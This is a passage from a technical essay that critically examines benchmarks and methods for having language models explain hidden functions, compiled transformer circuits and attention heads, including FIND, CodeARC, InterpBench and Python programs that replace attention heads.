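where f is the hidden function, g is the explainer's code, and x ranges from −128 to 128. The code passes if the error is below 0.1. For string code, the test is an exact match on ten strings. For prose, a judge model reads the description and three input–output pairs, one from the hidden function and two from other functions of the same kind, and picks the pair that fits. (For entity functions it chooses among three words.) It does this ten times per function, and guessing would score about 33%.

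The error formula looks like the NMSE defined earlier but divides by the size of the outputs instead of their variance. This makes the test easy to pass for functions with a large offset. For example, f(x) = 30 + 5 sin x is within the range of offsets and scales that FIND uses. Code that always returns 30 omits the sine term but still passes, with an error of about 0.014. If the formula divided by the variance, the same code would have an error of 1.

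### A curve with its drop in the wrong place

One published run shows what the pass mark lets through. The hidden function is

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Here it is flipped and stretched, so f stays at 9.7 for low values of x, drops steeply around x = 5.7, and stays at 0.7 for higher values.

GPT-4 knew none of this and could only query the function. It began with −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129, and got 9.7 for the first three (to within rounding) and 0.7 for the other two. Six more values placed the drop somewhere between −50 and 50. GPT-4 then requested every whole number in that range, a sensible experiment that returned everything it needed. Its final code, slightly tidied, was:

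```python
def g(x):
    if x <= -6:
        return 9.7
    if x <= 0:
        return 9.7 - 9 * ((x + 6) / 6) ** 2
    return 0.7
```

Both plateaus are right, but the drop is in the wrong place:

| x | −6 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden function | 9.70 | 9.70 | 9.70 | 8.05 | 3.81 | 1.23 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4's code | 9.70 | 7.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

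GPT-4 had misread its own data. It also reported noise in the falling stretch, where the function has none. The value at 0, which its first query returned, was enough to show that the code was wrong. But GPT-4 used its one command only to query the hidden function and never ran its own program. In the loop described earlier, a script would have run the program on the recorded values and returned the mismatch at 0 as one of the worst errors.

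The code passes, with an error of about 0.04. It is off by more than 0.1 at only 13 of the 257 whole numbers in the range, and the long plateau at 9.7, which it gets right, makes up most of the denominator. For a function of this shape, the code could misplace the drop by about 15 units and still pass. Dividing by the variance instead would raise the error to 0.10, right at the pass mark.

Corrupted intervals can also go unnoticed. Suppose the hidden function is |x| except on an interval of length 20, where it takes random values near 64, the average of |x|. Code that returns |x| everywhere has an error below 0.05 wherever the interval lies. A pass on a numeric function therefore shows only that the code has the right overall shape. Thresholds and exceptions, which are often what matters about a unit, need a separate check on the inputs near them.

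### What the gap between code and prose shows

Schwettmann and colleagues tested several models as agents that chose their own queries. These are the percentages they reported for three of them:

| Explainer | Numeric functions, code | String functions, code | String functions, prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 13 | 66 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 23 | 82 |

Llama-2's prose descriptions did no better than guessing, and the model often made up the function's outputs instead of requesting them. All of these models are from 2023 or earlier, so the absolute scores are outdated. The gap between GPT-4's two scores on string functions is still worth explaining, because the code and the prose came from the same runs and used the same evidence.

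Guessing accounts for only a small part of the gap between 82% and 23%. If the judge guesses whenever a description doesn't help, a score of 82% means that the description helped about 73% of the time.

The bigger reason is that the prose test is much easier. If a function turns "apple" into "flppa" and the explainer notices only the reversal, its code fails on every word and scores 0%. Its description, "reverses the word", is wrong in the same way, but a judge choosing between "flppa", "APPLE" and "appld" will still pick the right one, so the description could score 100%.

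The judge may also have raised the scores by filling in what vague descriptions left out, as a capable simulator can. It was a version of Vicuna that Schwettmann and colleagues had fine-tuned on correct descriptions of FIND's functions, so it was familiar with the benchmark. Given a correct description of a string function, it picked the right pair 96% of the time, compared with 35% for Vicuna without the fine-tuning.

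Results on the relation functions suggest that the test is forgiving. GPT-4 almost always described a function with an exception, such as "except in Asia", as if it had none. Yet it scored slightly higher on the relations with exceptions than on those without. Only two of the ten test items per function came from the exception, and the judge could still choose the right pair for the other eight.

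The gap shows that a description can be good enough to recognize a function but too imprecise to reproduce it. It doesn't show that prose is the better format for explanations, or that GPT-4 understood the string functions and merely failed to code them, although the latter may have happened in some cases. Separating these possibilities would require scoring the code and the descriptions on the same test. For example, one could run the code on the judge's three inputs and pick the pair closest to the code's output, or have a second model translate each description into code and then require an exact match.

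FIND also compares three ways for the explainer to get its examples. In the first, GPT-4 chose all its own queries. In the second, it received ten inputs, two that fitted the concept and eight that didn't, and could not make its own queries. In the third, it received the ten inputs and could then make its own queries.

| GPT-4's evidence | Entity functions (%) | Relation functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
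| Its own queries only | 56 | 78 |
| Ten starting inputs only | 89 | 74 |
| Both | 89 | 92 |

Success on entity functions depended heavily on the starting inputs. Without them, the models tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids. On relations, where almost any country or river is a useful query, the combination did best. Both results fit the finding that MAIA did worse without its strongest real examples. However, the inputs in FIND came from lists that people had written for each concept, so they were probably much cleaner than a real unit's top examples.

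### CodeARC and the value of a counterexample

FIND's published scores cover no models later than GPT-4. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 later models on a harder version of the same problem, though it was not designed to study neurons. It uses 1,114 Python functions from three public sets of programming exercises, mostly from one with competition-style problems, and leaves out the written instructions. The explainer starts with ten input–output pairs and can then query the hidden function on inputs it chooses, up to 30 pairs in all.

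CodeARC's other source of evidence is an oracle. The explainer submits a program, and two testing tools search for an input on which the program and the hidden function give different outputs. If they find one, the explainer receives the input and both outputs and can try again. It can consult the oracle twice, and it succeeds if its final program passes. No tool can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so a pass means only that the tools found no difference.

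| Model | Solved, function name hidden (%) | Solved, function name shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7 | 59.5 |
| o1-mini | 47.7 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3 | 49.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8 | 11.0 |

The top three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also needed fewer queries than the others. All 18 models are old by 2026 standards, so the ranking matters less than what the runs show about evidence. Seeing a name such as `is_palindrome` helped every model. The hidden functions came from public exercises, so the name may have helped partly by letting models recognize the exercise.

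The most useful result for explaining units is that programs often fit all the examples and are still wrong. Of o3-mini's first attempts, 67.6% reproduced the ten starting pairs, but only 38.9% passed the oracle, so more than four in ten of the programs that fitted every example were wrong. Wang and colleagues rarely saw this on ARC, where a program has to reproduce whole grids, but many CodeARC functions return as little as a yes or no. A unit that is inactive on most tokens is closer to CodeARC in this respect.

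Counterexamples helped more than extra queries did. Across both versions of the benchmark, o3-mini's success rate rose from 38.9% for its first program to 56.1% by the end of the run. The oracle could give it at most one counterexample in time for it to act on. Raising the limit on observed pairs from 10 to 30 increased the success rate from 51.3% to 56.1%. Counterexamples may help more because each one is an input on which the explainer's current program fails, whereas the inputs the explainer chooses to query may not expose an error.

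In one run, the hidden function checked whether all the items in a list were different. The model's first program compared them in pairs and fitted all the examples. The oracle then found a list with items that Python can't put in a set. The hidden function raised an error on it, but the model's program did not:

```python
def first_attempt(items):
    return all(a != b for i, a in enumerate(items) for b in items[:i])

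def second_attempt(items):
    return len(set(items)) == len(items)
```

A single odd input produced an error, from which the model inferred that the hidden function used a set. Its second attempt passed.

For a unit, the error report in the revision loop serves as the oracle. A counterexample proves a program wrong in CodeARC, but it may just be noise for a real unit, because a program will nearly always disagree with the unit on some inputs.

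### Transformers compiled from known programs

The functions in FIND and CodeARC are isolated scripts. A real unit is part of a network, where a researcher can also inspect the weights and intervene on activations. Networks compiled with Tracr allow this too, and their code is known. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use as their main example a RASP program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the notation used earlier:

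```
is_x       = (token == "x")
frac_prevs = aggregate(select(key=position, query=position, key <= query), is_x)
```

For the tokens "x a c x", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program, with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
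3. Translate each node separately into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that nothing is computed before the values it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and connect the blocks.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the compiled network, an MLP computes `is_x`, and then one attention head averages the result by weighting the current and all earlier tokens equally. The correct explanation of this head is known exactly, which is rare for attention heads. The first row of its grid should have a weight of 1 on the first token, the second row 1/2 on each of the first two, and so on. Researchers can compare an explainer's program with that rule on every possible input.

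But compiled networks are unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own part of the residual stream. Real networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions (superposition), which is one reason single neurons are so hard to explain. Lindner and colleagues compressed some of their networks to force variables to overlap, but according to *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), the components that were entirely zero stayed that way.

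InterpBench tries to get realistic weights and a known answer at the same time. It consists of 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on RASP programs. In each case, Gupta and colleagues started with a network from Tracr, set up a new transformer with spare attention heads, and decided which of its heads and MLPs should do the work of which compiled part. These parts make up the circuit, meaning the components that together carry out the task. They then trained the new network to meet three requirements:

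- Its output is correct on ordinary inputs.
- Swaps inside the circuit have the intended effect. The training script runs the network on one input but replaces the output of one circuit component with its value from another input. It makes the corresponding swap in the compiled network, and the two results should match.
- Swaps outside the circuit have no effect on the output.

The third requirement is new. Earlier training methods had only the first two, and their networks could give the right answers while components outside the circuit did part of the computation. The 16 main networks met the second and third requirements on every validation example. Their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's are, and a standard method for finding circuits also behaved on them more as it does on ordinarily trained networks.

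InterpBench's training fixes what a whole head or MLP contributes to the output, but not what any single neuron in the MLP does or exactly which weight matrix a head uses. There is therefore no known code to compare with a program for either. Each network also performs only one task, which leaves too few features for superposition to appear. Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as unsuitable for evaluating descriptions of functions the way FIND does.

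Networks with known programs also allow a larger test of the earlier point that different programs can give the same outputs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, chose the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting. In Python, the two approaches look roughly like this:

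```python
def by_sorting(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers) == list(range(1, 11))

def by_counting(numbers):
    return len(set(numbers)) == 10
```

The six programs agree on every permitted input, since the lists contain ten numbers and no values outside the range. Using the InterpBench method, Sun and Toneva made 100 transformers for each program, and all 600 had an accuracy above 96%. The programs could be told apart by the networks' internal states, but not by their outputs. Sun and Toneva measured how interchangeable two sets of networks are, based on how well a linear transformation maps the states of one set onto those of the other. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 with each other on average, while sorting and counting programs scored 0.01.

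### Agents on known circuits and on trained ones

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses InterpBench to test agents' explanations. It takes 84 of the benchmark's circuits, with 163 components, and traces each component to the line of RASP code it implements, which serves as the hidden answer. The agent receives the circuit and five examples of the task. For each component, it chooses one of five categories, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a condition, and describes the role in a sentence. It also has to say in prose what the whole network does, so no part of its explanation is code.

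The agent observes a component's activations, states a hypothesis, and tests it by writing Python that changes the activations. It can state up to three hypotheses per component. Two language models grade the prose, and the lower grade counts.

| Model | Correct category (%) | Description score (%) | Task identified (%) | Code ran without error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 52 |
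| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 58 | 75 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 59 | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67 | 25 | 25 | 62 |

The categories seem easy to guess and not very informative. An agent that always answered "mapper", the most common category, would be right 44% of the time, and Qwen got 67% right while describing the roles badly. The stronger models mostly drew sensible hypotheses from their observations but had more trouble testing them. In a sample of 17 components, GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. When the tests were left out, the share of tasks identified fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini, from 75% to 65% for Claude, and by three points or less for the other two models.

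An agent can give the right answer without investigating the network. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the network.

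They then tried the agent on a circuit in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. The circuit adds three numbers and has ten components. Human raters compared the agent's descriptions with roles that the team had established through interventions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

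Gemini had the best description and task scores on the known circuits but got only one component right on the Llama circuit. This is a single circuit, so the exact ranking could easily change with another. Some components of the Llama circuit seem to carry the answer when their contents are read out, but removing them hardly matters. Gemini often treated such signals as causes. InterpBench's training makes the listed components responsible for the output, so an agent rarely loses points there for assuming that every signal matters.

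The same concern applies to hidden functions in general. Schwettmann and colleagues call FIND a test of necessary but not sufficient abilities, though even "necessary" is a little strong. Misreading where a curve drops would also spoil an explanation of a neuron. But getting one letter of a string wrong loses a program every point under exact match, while a similarly small error in an activation would barely change a correlation. Success on hidden functions carries over to trained units even less reliably than failure does. An explainer can rely on a hidden function having a short rule and can recognize that rule when it fits. With a trained unit, it also has to judge how much of the activity a rule should explain and when to stop adding conditions, and none of these benchmarks tests that.

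The alternative is to use trained networks that people have already analyzed, and treat the published findings as the right answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did this with six published circuits and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent's descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones, but Claude may have been recalling the published findings. The best-known circuit is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When asked about this circuit without running any experiments, Claude listed individual attention heads by layer and number, along with their roles. Khan and colleagues had left the same task out of their benchmark to avoid this kind of recall.

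To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. The agent's accuracy changed little until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. So the agent was using the experiments, but its accuracy under moderate noise could have come from memory or from patterns that were still visible. Letting the agent design its own experiments didn't clearly help. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component but did only about as well as a single request to Claude that included a fixed set of results.

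The team also proposed a test that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The test gives a grouping of heads a higher score when heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five tasks tested, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test can show that two heads belong together, but not that the description of what they do is right.

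Some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts the preceding token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would therefore have lost marks for a defensible answer. The one-token-back program described earlier expresses the same claim as the label, but running it on those texts would have revealed the 42% figure. A program recalled from memory would still have to predict the head's attention weights on new text.

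## Python programs that predict and replace attention heads

Hayes and colleagues wrote a program for every attention head in four language models, then ran the models with many of those programs in place of the heads' own attention weights. BERT-base and GPT-2 small have 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B has 704 and Llama-3B has 672, for a total of 1,664 programs. The researchers believe these are the first explanations in code to work at the scale of modern language models.

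### Nine cents per head

For each head, a script recorded attention grids on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Hayes and colleagues chose it because simple text makes it easier to isolate what a head does. The script kept the largest 2.5% of the attention weights and listed them as pairs of tokens. The explainer, Claude Sonnet 4, then received a prompt of about 4,000 tokens with these pairs and instructions to write a Python function that turns a sentence into a complete grid.

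The filter limits what the explainer can find. In a left-to-right model, the grid for a 20-token sentence has 210 permitted cells. If the filter applies to each sentence separately, the explainer receives about five of them, but its program has to fill 20 rows. For a head that mostly attends to the first token, nearly all five will point to that token, and the explainer won't receive the weaker weights, which might distinguish this head from similar ones.

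Programs that failed to run got the worst possible score. The script ranked the others by their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real grids:

JSD(A, Â) = ½ KL(A ‖ M) + ½ KL(Â ‖ M), where M = (A + Â)/2

Here A is the real grid, Â is the predicted one, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. A direct KL(A ‖ Â) would be infinite whenever a program gave zero weight to a token that the head attends to at all, and most programs output many zeros. Comparing each grid with the average of the two avoids this. The best candidate went through one round of revision, and the version that did better on held-out sentences became the head's program.

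The whole library cost about $150 in model calls, or nine cents per head. That is very cheap, but it produced fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, an average of under 2.5 per head. By comparison, Wang and colleagues generated 64 hypotheses for each ARC puzzle.

### What IoU rewards on an attention grid

Hayes and colleagues report the final fit as IoU, in a form that works for weights:

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

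The formula simplifies because every row of an attention grid sums to 1. The smaller and the larger of two numbers add up to the same total as the numbers themselves, so for two grids of n rows, the minimums and maximums together add up to 2n. Let m be the share of attention that the program puts in the right place. The minimums then add up to mn and the maximums to (2 − m)n, so

IoU = m / (2 − m).

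The invented four-token head from earlier mostly attends one token back. The one-token-back program matches 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of the attention in the four rows, so m is 0.85 and the IoU is 0.74. A program that always predicts the first token matches 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, for an IoU of 0.36. Most of that score comes from the first two rows, where the two programs make the same prediction.

Many heads put most of their weight on the first token. If a head puts 80% there, a program that always points to the first token has an m of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.67. The table compares this program with two other simple programs on a 20-token text, assuming the head spreads the remaining 20% evenly. This program's IoU in the table is slightly above 0.67 because it always gets the first row of the attention matrix right.

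| Program | Share placed correctly (m) | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first token | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Equal weight on the current and all earlier tokens | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One random permitted token per row | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Hayes and colleagues compare their programs with baselines like the last two, and with one that points every row to the same randomly chosen token. They do not report a baseline that always points to the first token, which would take one line of code (`grid[:, 0] = 1`). That baseline matters because first-token programs are the best fit for a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads. In Llama-3B, a few recurring programs cover nearly all the heads, and many of those also attend mainly to the first token. Without the baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the average fit comes from anything more specific than attention to the first token.

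### The fits, and two sets of averages

For each head, Hayes and colleagues scored both the program written for it and the best-fitting program from the library for the whole model. The averages in the main text differ from those in the appendix:

| Model | Best in library, main text | Best in library, appendix | Written for the head, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
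| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

For GPT-2, an IoU of 0.61 means that the program places about 76% of the attention correctly, and 0.69 means about 82%. The lower figures are safer to quote. Llama-3B has the highest average in the main text, 0.79, but the appendix describes its scores as generally moderate compared with the confident matches in GPT-2. BERT fits worst in both the main text and the appendix. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to its two-way attention, which leaves more possible patterns to predict. In one of their BERT examples, the program predicts that each token attends to itself, but the real head doesn't show this pattern.

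They suggest that fit improves with size because heads in larger models have narrower jobs. The number of available programs could also contribute, since the best of a larger set tends to be better. GPT-2's heads had 144 programs to choose from and TinyLlama's had 704, but this can't explain why Llama-3B, with 672, did better than TinyLlama. Larger models might also put more of their attention on the first token, which the missing baseline would have shown.

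A substantial fraction of heads score below 0.60 even with the best program from the library. Hayes and colleagues also acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are not particularly complex.

### Why heads attend to the first token

A head cannot attend to nothing, because softmax makes every row add up to 1. When it has nothing to contribute, it often puts its weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, describe a second regularity that goes with this. Each token supplies information to a head through a value vector, and the sink token's value vector is much smaller than the others. The head's output at position t is the weighted sum

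oₜ = Σⱼ Aₜⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value vector of token j. If the first token's vector is close to zero, weight on that token adds almost nothing to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) rewrites the sum as a gate. Rescale the weights on all the other tokens so that they add up to 1, take the weighted average of their value vectors, and multiply by one minus the weight on the first token. So the first-token weight works like a volume control, and a head with 95% of its attention there is nearly silent.

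The first-token sink is hard to remove by design. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a separate, learnable sink absorbed much of the idle attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. However, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the sink disappears in Mistral and LLaMA models when the input is just the first token repeated, so a program that predicts attention to the first token would be wrong on those inputs.

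Guo and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer in which the working and idle states of a head are easy to see. In their artificial text, each character usually depends on the one before it, according to fixed probabilities. But after "t", "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the one before that trigger. The MLP learned the probabilities and the single attention head learned the copying. At a trigger the head attends to the preceding character, and everywhere else it rests on the marker that starts the text. A program for it is short:

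```python
def attention(tokens):
    grid = np.zeros((len(tokens), len(tokens)))
    for i, t in enumerate(tokens):
        source = i - 1 if i > 0 and t in {"t", "e", " "} else 0
        grid[i, source] = 1
    return grid
```

If a quarter of the characters are triggers, a program that always points to the first token would place 75% of the attention correctly and get an IoU of 0.60, about the average for GPT-2 in the appendix. But it would be wrong on every trigger, and those are the only characters on which the head does anything.

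Leaving out the first column before computing the IoU would correct this. The first-token program would then get 0, and the program above would get 1. A separate score could measure how well a program predicts the gate, since knowing when a head is active is part of explaining it.

### When another head's program fits better

In both models in the table, the best program in the library fits a head much better on average than the program written for that head. In TinyLlama, the average fit rises from 0.28 to 0.67.

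One reason is that the explainer had few attempts, so some heads ended up with a bad program. An IoU of 0.28 means only about 44% of the attention is in the right place. Another reason is that many heads do nearly the same thing, and a large library contains many variants of the same program. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token and 20% on the current one, the simple first-token program scores 0.67, while a variant written for a similar head, with the 80/20 split built in, would score 1.

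As in the revision loop, choosing the program with the highest score also inflates that score somewhat if the same sentences are used to choose the program and to report its score. But if all 704 programs were equally good and each average had an independent sampling error of 0.01, luck would add only about 0.03, so it can't explain a rise of 0.39.

The higher scores, 0.61 and 0.67, are therefore mostly real as predictions, but they measure how much of a model's attention a library of short programs can cover. Only the scores of 0.46 and 0.28 measure how well a language model can write down a head's rule from its weights. The library is closer to the ready-made tests that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons, except that a language model wrote the programs.

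A program can accurately describe a head even if the explainer wrote it for another one. But choosing programs by IoU favors those that correctly predict idle attention. Suppose the explainer had studied the copying head and found all three triggers, but wrongly predicted that every other character attends to itself. This program would place 25% of the attention correctly and score 0.14. Choosing by IoU would replace it with the library's first-token program, which scores 0.60 but contains nothing about copying.

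This also affects Hayes and colleagues' map of GPT-2. They had the explainer sort the programs into six categories and colored each head by the category of its best-fitting program. First-token programs dominate the early layers, and programs based on grammar are more common in the middle layers. Hayes and colleagues warn that these broad categories may hide large differences in behavior, and a head in the first-token category may well have a function that its program doesn't capture.

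### Running the models with programs inside

While running each model, Hayes and colleagues replaced a head's real attention weights with its program's grid. They replaced heads in order of IoU, starting with the best fits, and left the rest of each head unchanged, including its value vectors. The program therefore determines where the head gets its information, while the trained network still determines what information it takes.

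The measure of damage was perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. With 25% of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens fell by about 14%. The test used TinyStories, the same kind of text from which the explainer had written the programs. A baseline with a fixed positional pattern did far worse, raising TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000% with only 5% of the heads replaced.

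The second test used six sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Test | Subject |
|---|---|
| SciQ, ARC-Easy | School science |
| PIQA | How to do everyday physical tasks |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible continuation of a description |
| Social IQA | People's motives and reactions |
| COPA | Causes and effects |

In all four models, replacing up to 30% or 40% of the heads caused no significant loss of accuracy. These questions are quite unlike children's stories, so the result is better evidence than the perplexity test that the programs work on new text. But multiple choice is an insensitive measure, because the model only has to rank the right answer first, and a small model that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose. Some models improved slightly when a few heads were replaced. Hayes and colleagues suspect an effect like that of pruning, in which removing parts of a network can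 improve its performance.

They conclude that the programs "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30% to 40% of all heads. Part of their argument is that programs with higher IoU tended to raise perplexity less, with a rank correlation stronger than −0.9 across pairs of heads and programs in every model. This is useful for deciding which heads to replace, but it has two possible explanations. Accurate programs may preserve what a head does, or idle heads may be both easy to predict and easy to do without. Comparing several programs of different quality on the same head would distinguish between these explanations, because the head's importance would be constant.

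### Removing the heads instead

A simpler control is to set a head's contribution to zero instead of replacing the head with a program. When up to a quarter of TinyLlama's heads were replaced, zeroing did as well as the programs.

The first heads to be replaced are those with the highest IoU, and many of them attend mostly to the first token. A head's output is a sum of value vectors weighted by attention, so a first-token program outputs the first token's value vector, which is close to zero. Removing the head makes the output exactly zero. The original output was also small, because tokens with larger value vectors received little weight. The rest of the model therefore receives nearly the same input in all three cases and can hardly respond differently.

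A program that describes such a head as attending to the first token is still correct. It predicts the attention weights and is consistent with the model not needing the head on this text. But describing an inactive head is a much smaller achievement than capturing a function. Heads are more informative when zeroing them damages the model but replacing them with the program does not, because the program must then have kept something the model uses. It would help to report the share of these heads next to the share replaced.

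Other researchers have found that models can do without many of their heads. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) zeroed heads in 14 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, choosing the heads separately for each input. On average, they could zero about 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within about one percentage point of the original.

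The average size of a head's output was a more reliable guide to which heads could be zeroed than its average weight on the first token. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected heads only by first-token weight, they could zero fewer than 5%, though the share was about 11% for Qwen2.5-14B, the best case, and about 0.4% to 2% for the OLMo-2 models. A head can put little weight on the first token and still write almost nothing, if the tokens it attends to all have small value vectors. It can also put most of its weight on the first token and still write something from the other tokens that affects the model's performance.

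*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results for the first-token measure. It found that removing any one of the heads with the highest average weight on the first token consistently had little effect on MMLU scores, especially in deeper layers. The results may differ because the models were different, or because heads were removed one at a time instead of many at once. A high first-token score is a reason to test whether a head is idle, and zeroing the head shows whether it is idle on a given text.

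Hayes and colleagues also ran a control with programs from the wrong category. This tests whether any regular attention pattern would work as well, but it is an easier benchmark to beat than zeroing the heads. A wrong pattern makes a head copy real information to positions where it normally writes nothing, and later layers then process that information. In TinyLlama, zeroing a quarter of the heads was about as safe as replacing them with programs, but applying the positional baseline's bad pattern to 5% of heads ruined the model's predictions.

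### Rules for what a head writes

Explaining a head's output also avoids giving credit for idle attention. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and looked for rules that predict when each feature is active. Their basic rule has the form "A, later followed by B". For example, one feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.

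They read these rules from the weights. For a given output feature, they take the 100 input features whose value vectors would activate it most, and for each of those, the 100 features at the current token that would attend to it most strongly. They keep the most important of these 10,000 pairs and predict that the output feature is active wherever at least one of the kept pairs is present. Attention weight on the first token does not count, because a pair has to contribute through the value vectors.

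About 100 such rules described a majority of the features well, but that makes for a long program. The test set also had equal numbers of strongly active and inactive examples, which understates false alarms. Friedman and colleagues also found many rules of absence, in which one token prevents the response to another. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had such a rule. An explainer given only active examples would probably miss these rules.

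Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well. Hayes and colleagues found the opposite for the same model's attention weights, which were generally easier to predict in later layers. These findings are compatible, because a late head may attend to the first token most of the time, which makes its weights easy to predict, and do something complicated the rest of the time, which makes its output hard to predict. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because in the map of GPT-2, first-token programs dominate the early layers, where the fits are poorer.

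### Heads on text other than children's stories

A program written from one kind of text can fail to predict what a head does on another. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B (layer 16, head 25) that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia. An explainer that saw only Wikipedia articles would write a program that predicts attention to the first token, and the program would pass a test on held-out Wikipedia articles.

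The share of idle attention also changes with the text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked at the 15% of heads that put the most weight on the first token in an OLMo-2 model. On MMLU, these heads were concentrated in later layers and included over 60% of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA, which asks everyday physical questions, many were in early layers, including over half the heads in layer 3.

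Hayes and colleagues listed as an open question on their 2025 *ViewLLM* page whether heads keep the same function across all types of sentences. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence. They used *HeadVis*, an Anthropic tool for browsing a head's attention over a wide range of text, to study Claude Haiku 3.5, and found that a head's behavior on varied text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

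One early-layer head was already known to help the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On varied text, it also attends between the parts of years and long words. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also frequently attends between the parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three unrelated behaviors account for most of what Luger and colleagues saw the head do, and its internal vectors for them form separate clusters.

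Code suits a head like this, because each behavior becomes a condition:

```python
def line_width_head(tokens):
    grid = np.zeros((len(tokens), len(tokens)))
    last_break = 0
    for i, t in enumerate(tokens):
        source = 0                      # assumed resting place
        if i > 0 and tokens[i - 1].strip() == "1" and t.isdigit() and len(t) == 3:
            source = i - 1 if int(t) <= 986 else 0
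        elif continues_word(tokens, i):
            source = i - 1
        elif t == "\n":
            source, last_break = last_break, i
        grid[i, source] = 1
    return grid
```

Luger and colleagues found the limit of 986 by trying each year in the same sentence. The head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the attention patterns and the features behind them had suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. An explainer would need to run the same kind of test to find the limit, but the loop that produced the 1,664 programs could not run new text through the model.

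TinyStories consists of children's stories, which contain few years and few long words, so a head like this would show little there beyond its line-break behavior. A program with only the last condition might therefore fit very well. The question-answering tests would reveal the omission only if the missing behavior changed an answer.

*ViewLLM* proposed handling heads with several behaviors by adding patterns together, with weights chosen by linear regression. But the published function fits those weights to the real attention on the same sentence it then predicts. To be a testable explanation, it would have to learn the weights once and keep them fixed for new sentences.

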